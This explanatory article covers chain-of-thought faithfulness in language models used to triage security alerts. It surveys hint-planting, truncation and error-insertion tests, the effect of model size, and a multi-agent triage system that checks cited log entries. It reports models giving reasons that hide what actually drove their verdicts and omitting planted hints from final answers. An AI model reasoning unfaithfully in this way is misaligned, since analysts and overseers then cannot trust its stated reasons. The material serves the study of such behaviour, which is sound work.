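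| Fine-tuned | 26.9% | 98.1% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 15.6% | 96.9% | 99% |
| Flash-lite | 45.2% | 93.1% | 67% |

Almost all the events the trained models cited were attack events, but the models still closed 16% to 27% of the attack alerts. A model can evidently cite the right events and still misjudge them.

The models' summaries were of little use because they repeated a sentence from the training data, "The events match an attack pattern; escalate to an analyst". Every answer also gave a confidence of 0.9, the value in the training examples. Two models trained this way would give closely matching written reasons, but the match would be uninformative, as it is for a method that lists JavaScript, automatic actions and page count whatever the input.

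Retraining alone changed many verdicts. In three reinforcement learning runs that differed only in alert order and random sampling, the 4B model closed 57%, 68% and 86% of attack alerts of types missing from its training data. A comparison of a small and a large triage model therefore needs to measure how much verdicts, as well as reasons, change when the same model is retrained.

### Three tests of written reasoning

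A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model with 175 billion parameters relied on this text when answering eight sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects other than security.

One test cuts the model's reasoning short and asks for an answer immediately. If the answer is the same as with the full reasoning, the model probably didn't need the part that was cut. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of algebra problems, but on less than 10% of questions in three school-level science sets.

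Another test inserts an error into the model's written reasoning and lets the model continue. In one problem, 30% of people owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong answer, so it was using the written steps.

These two tests show whether an answer depends on the text, but the text can still omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers can test for such omissions by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, asked 12 open reasoning models 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints were tags that looked like an answer key, and others cited a professor's opinion. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

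### An alert with a planted threat label

Tsegai and colleagues describe an alert that shows why such a test would be useful in security. An employee's account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The logins were harmless, but a language model called them an attack. One reason it gave was the alert's "Valid Accounts" tag, which names an attack technique. The tag applies to every successful login, so it isn't evidence of an attack. The model's mention of the tag also doesn't show that the tag affected its verdict.

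A tester could use this alert to plant an irrelevant label, such as the name of an invented ransomware group:

1. Without the label, the model repeatedly calls the alert benign and explains that a mail program was probably reconnecting.
2. With the label, the model calls it malicious and explains that the logins were too fast for a person.
3. With a neutral label, such as "third floor", the verdict returns to benign.

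The ransomware label changed the verdict, but the model gave the speed of the logins as its reason, and that speed was the same throughout. The reason is therefore unfaithful. It would have been more faithful if it had mentioned the label, although the verdict would still have been wrong. If the verdict had never changed, the test would not have shown whether the reason was faithful.

The tester could apply the other two tests to any reasoning the model writes before its verdict, for example by changing "no failed logins" to "40 failed logins". If the model continued from the edited text and still called the alert benign, it probably wasn't relying on that sentence.

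Comparing two models requires knowing how often the label changes each model's verdict and how often the model mentions the label when it does. Suppose the label changes a small model's verdict on 30 of 100 harmless alerts, and the model mentions the label in 24 of those cases (80%). The label changes a larger model's verdict on 10 of 100, and that model mentions it in three (30%). The small model fails to mention the label's influence in six alerts and the larger one in seven, so an analyst would be misled about equally often.

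### Whether larger models are less faithful

Lanham and colleagues also compared models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters by measuring how often writing out the reasoning changed the answer. On seven of the eight sets of questions, writing it out changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's. They concluded that larger, more capable models often give less faithful reasoning, probably because they can answer without it.

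Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a flaw in this measure. A weak model that nearly always picks option A gives the same answer with or without reasoning, so its bias is mistaken for unfaithfulness. After they corrected for this bias, the less capable models no longer looked unfaithful. The corrected measure closely followed accuracy, so it may mainly show which models can answer without writing out their reasoning.

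Newer results are mixed. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) used a puzzle in which models track four letters as they swap between boxes. The models write the position of every letter after each swap. Xin replaced one written position with a wrong one and checked whether the model continued from it. The table shows the outcomes for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Continued correctly from the wrong position | Returned to the true positions | Made other errors | Gave no usable answer |
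|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 3% | 55% | 24% |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 2% | 7% | 0% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The share that followed the edit also rose with size in two other families. It went from 27% to 98% in Gemma 3 (1 to 12 billion parameters) and from 7% to 73% in Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion). Xin concludes that larger models rely more on their written steps when a task requires them. No model with up to 14 billion parameters could reliably solve puzzles with four or more swaps without writing the steps.

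Part of this rise measures skill rather than reliance. To count as following the edit, a model has to carry out the remaining swaps correctly, which the smallest model usually couldn't do. When the smallest model ended up on either the edited path or the true one, it was on the edited path about 86% of the time (18 of 21 cases). The trend remained when Xin looked only at puzzles where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit, but this control doesn't ensure that the model can complete the later steps.

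On easier questions, larger models still seem to settle on an answer sooner. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and smaller models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs. On general knowledge questions, the probes could predict the largest model's answer almost from the start, well before its text revealed the answer. For the smallest model, the probes' accuracy started near chance. Results were similar for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so accuracy did not rise steadily with size.

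For DeepSeek-R1, this gap between the activations and the text nearly disappeared on graduate-level science questions. Such a probe could therefore serve as an internal check on written reasons, at least on easier questions.

Model size poorly predicted whether models mentioned a planted hint. In Young's tests, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers it influenced, and the number of active parameters explained only 7% of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters did so for 56.3% and 81.0% of these answers.

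Even the direction of the trend can depend on how the reasoning is judged. With a Claude model as Young's main judge, the measured acknowledgment rate rose from 56.9% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to 81.0% for the 32-billion version. With a second method, combining keyword rules and three other language models, it fell from 80.2% to 71.9%.

The trend reported in 2023 has therefore not held in general. Larger models may rely less on their written reasoning than smaller ones when they can answer without it, and at least as much when they can't. None of these comparisons used security alerts. An alert that matches a familiar attack may resemble the easy questions, while one that requires piecing together events from several machines may be more like the box puzzle.

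The short reason an analyst reads may also omit more than the model's full reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. However, the models had to select one option, so some final answers may have been too short to mention a hint, and a two-sentence alert summary also leaves little room.

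### Three kinds of agreement

A small and a large triage model can agree on the verdict, on the evidence they cite, or on the evidence they actually use.

Agreement on verdicts is the easiest to measure. Tsegai and colleagues ran the same triage system with Qwen3.5 9B and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 300 alerts. The two models made equal numbers of each kind of error and disagreed on only two alerts. Other models did much worse, and larger models did not always score higher. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.95, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.66. The larger model did do better within the Llama family, where the 8-billion-parameter version scored only 0.10. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a separate test of four models, found a consistent gap in triage accuracy between advanced and lighter models.

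Matching citations don't show that two models used the same evidence. Suppose an alert has a threat label and two log events, one for a new device and one for a large download. Both models call it malicious and cite both events. A tester then removes the label and the two events, one at a time.

| Item removed | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Malicious | Malicious |
| New device | Benign | Malicious |
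| Large download | Benign | Malicious |
| Threat label | Malicious | Benign |

The models reach the same verdict and cite the same items, so the Jaccard similarity of their citations is 1. But the small model's verdict depends on the two events, while the large model's depends on the label, which neither model cited. Their written reasons could still match word for word. The tester should also remove items in pairs, because removing one event won't change the verdict if another is enough to produce it.

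### Citations that an analyst can check

Requiring a model to cite log entries makes its reasons easier to verify. Tsegai and colleagues built a triage system called AIDA around a permanent record of every search and its results. One language model agent searches the logs and proposes a verdict that cites entries in the record. A second agent checks the claims against those entries without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third makes the decision or requests more evidence.

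In the mail server case, the second agent pointed out that the record contained no failed logins and no outside address, and the third agent then changed the verdict to benign. In the main test, the third agent overturned 31 of the 1,247 proposed verdicts, all correctly. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while five standard ways of using the same model each missed at least 40.4%. The second agent's own contribution is less certain, because removing it made no statistically significant difference on 300 alerts.

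Asking a model to review its own reasons worked badly. One of the standard approaches changed 95 verdicts on review, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. In 74 of those cases the model had found no new log entries, so most of the changes came from reinterpreting the same evidence.

Citations are less helpful when a model bases its verdict on an empty search. Another standard approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. AIDA records an empty search separately from a failed one, so an analyst can see what the model searched for. But in a second set of alerts, AIDA missed an attack because its search found only the original alert, and all three agents accepted the incomplete evidence.

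An analyst can check whether a cited entry exists and supports the claim, but not whether it affected the verdict or whether the model omitted something more important. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested how analysts use AIDA's record.

The record could also help a company compare an old triage model with a new one. If each model runs its own searches, their citations may differ only because the searches returned different entries. A tester could instead give both models the same stored entries, compare their citations, and then remove entries and labels to see which ones change each verdict.
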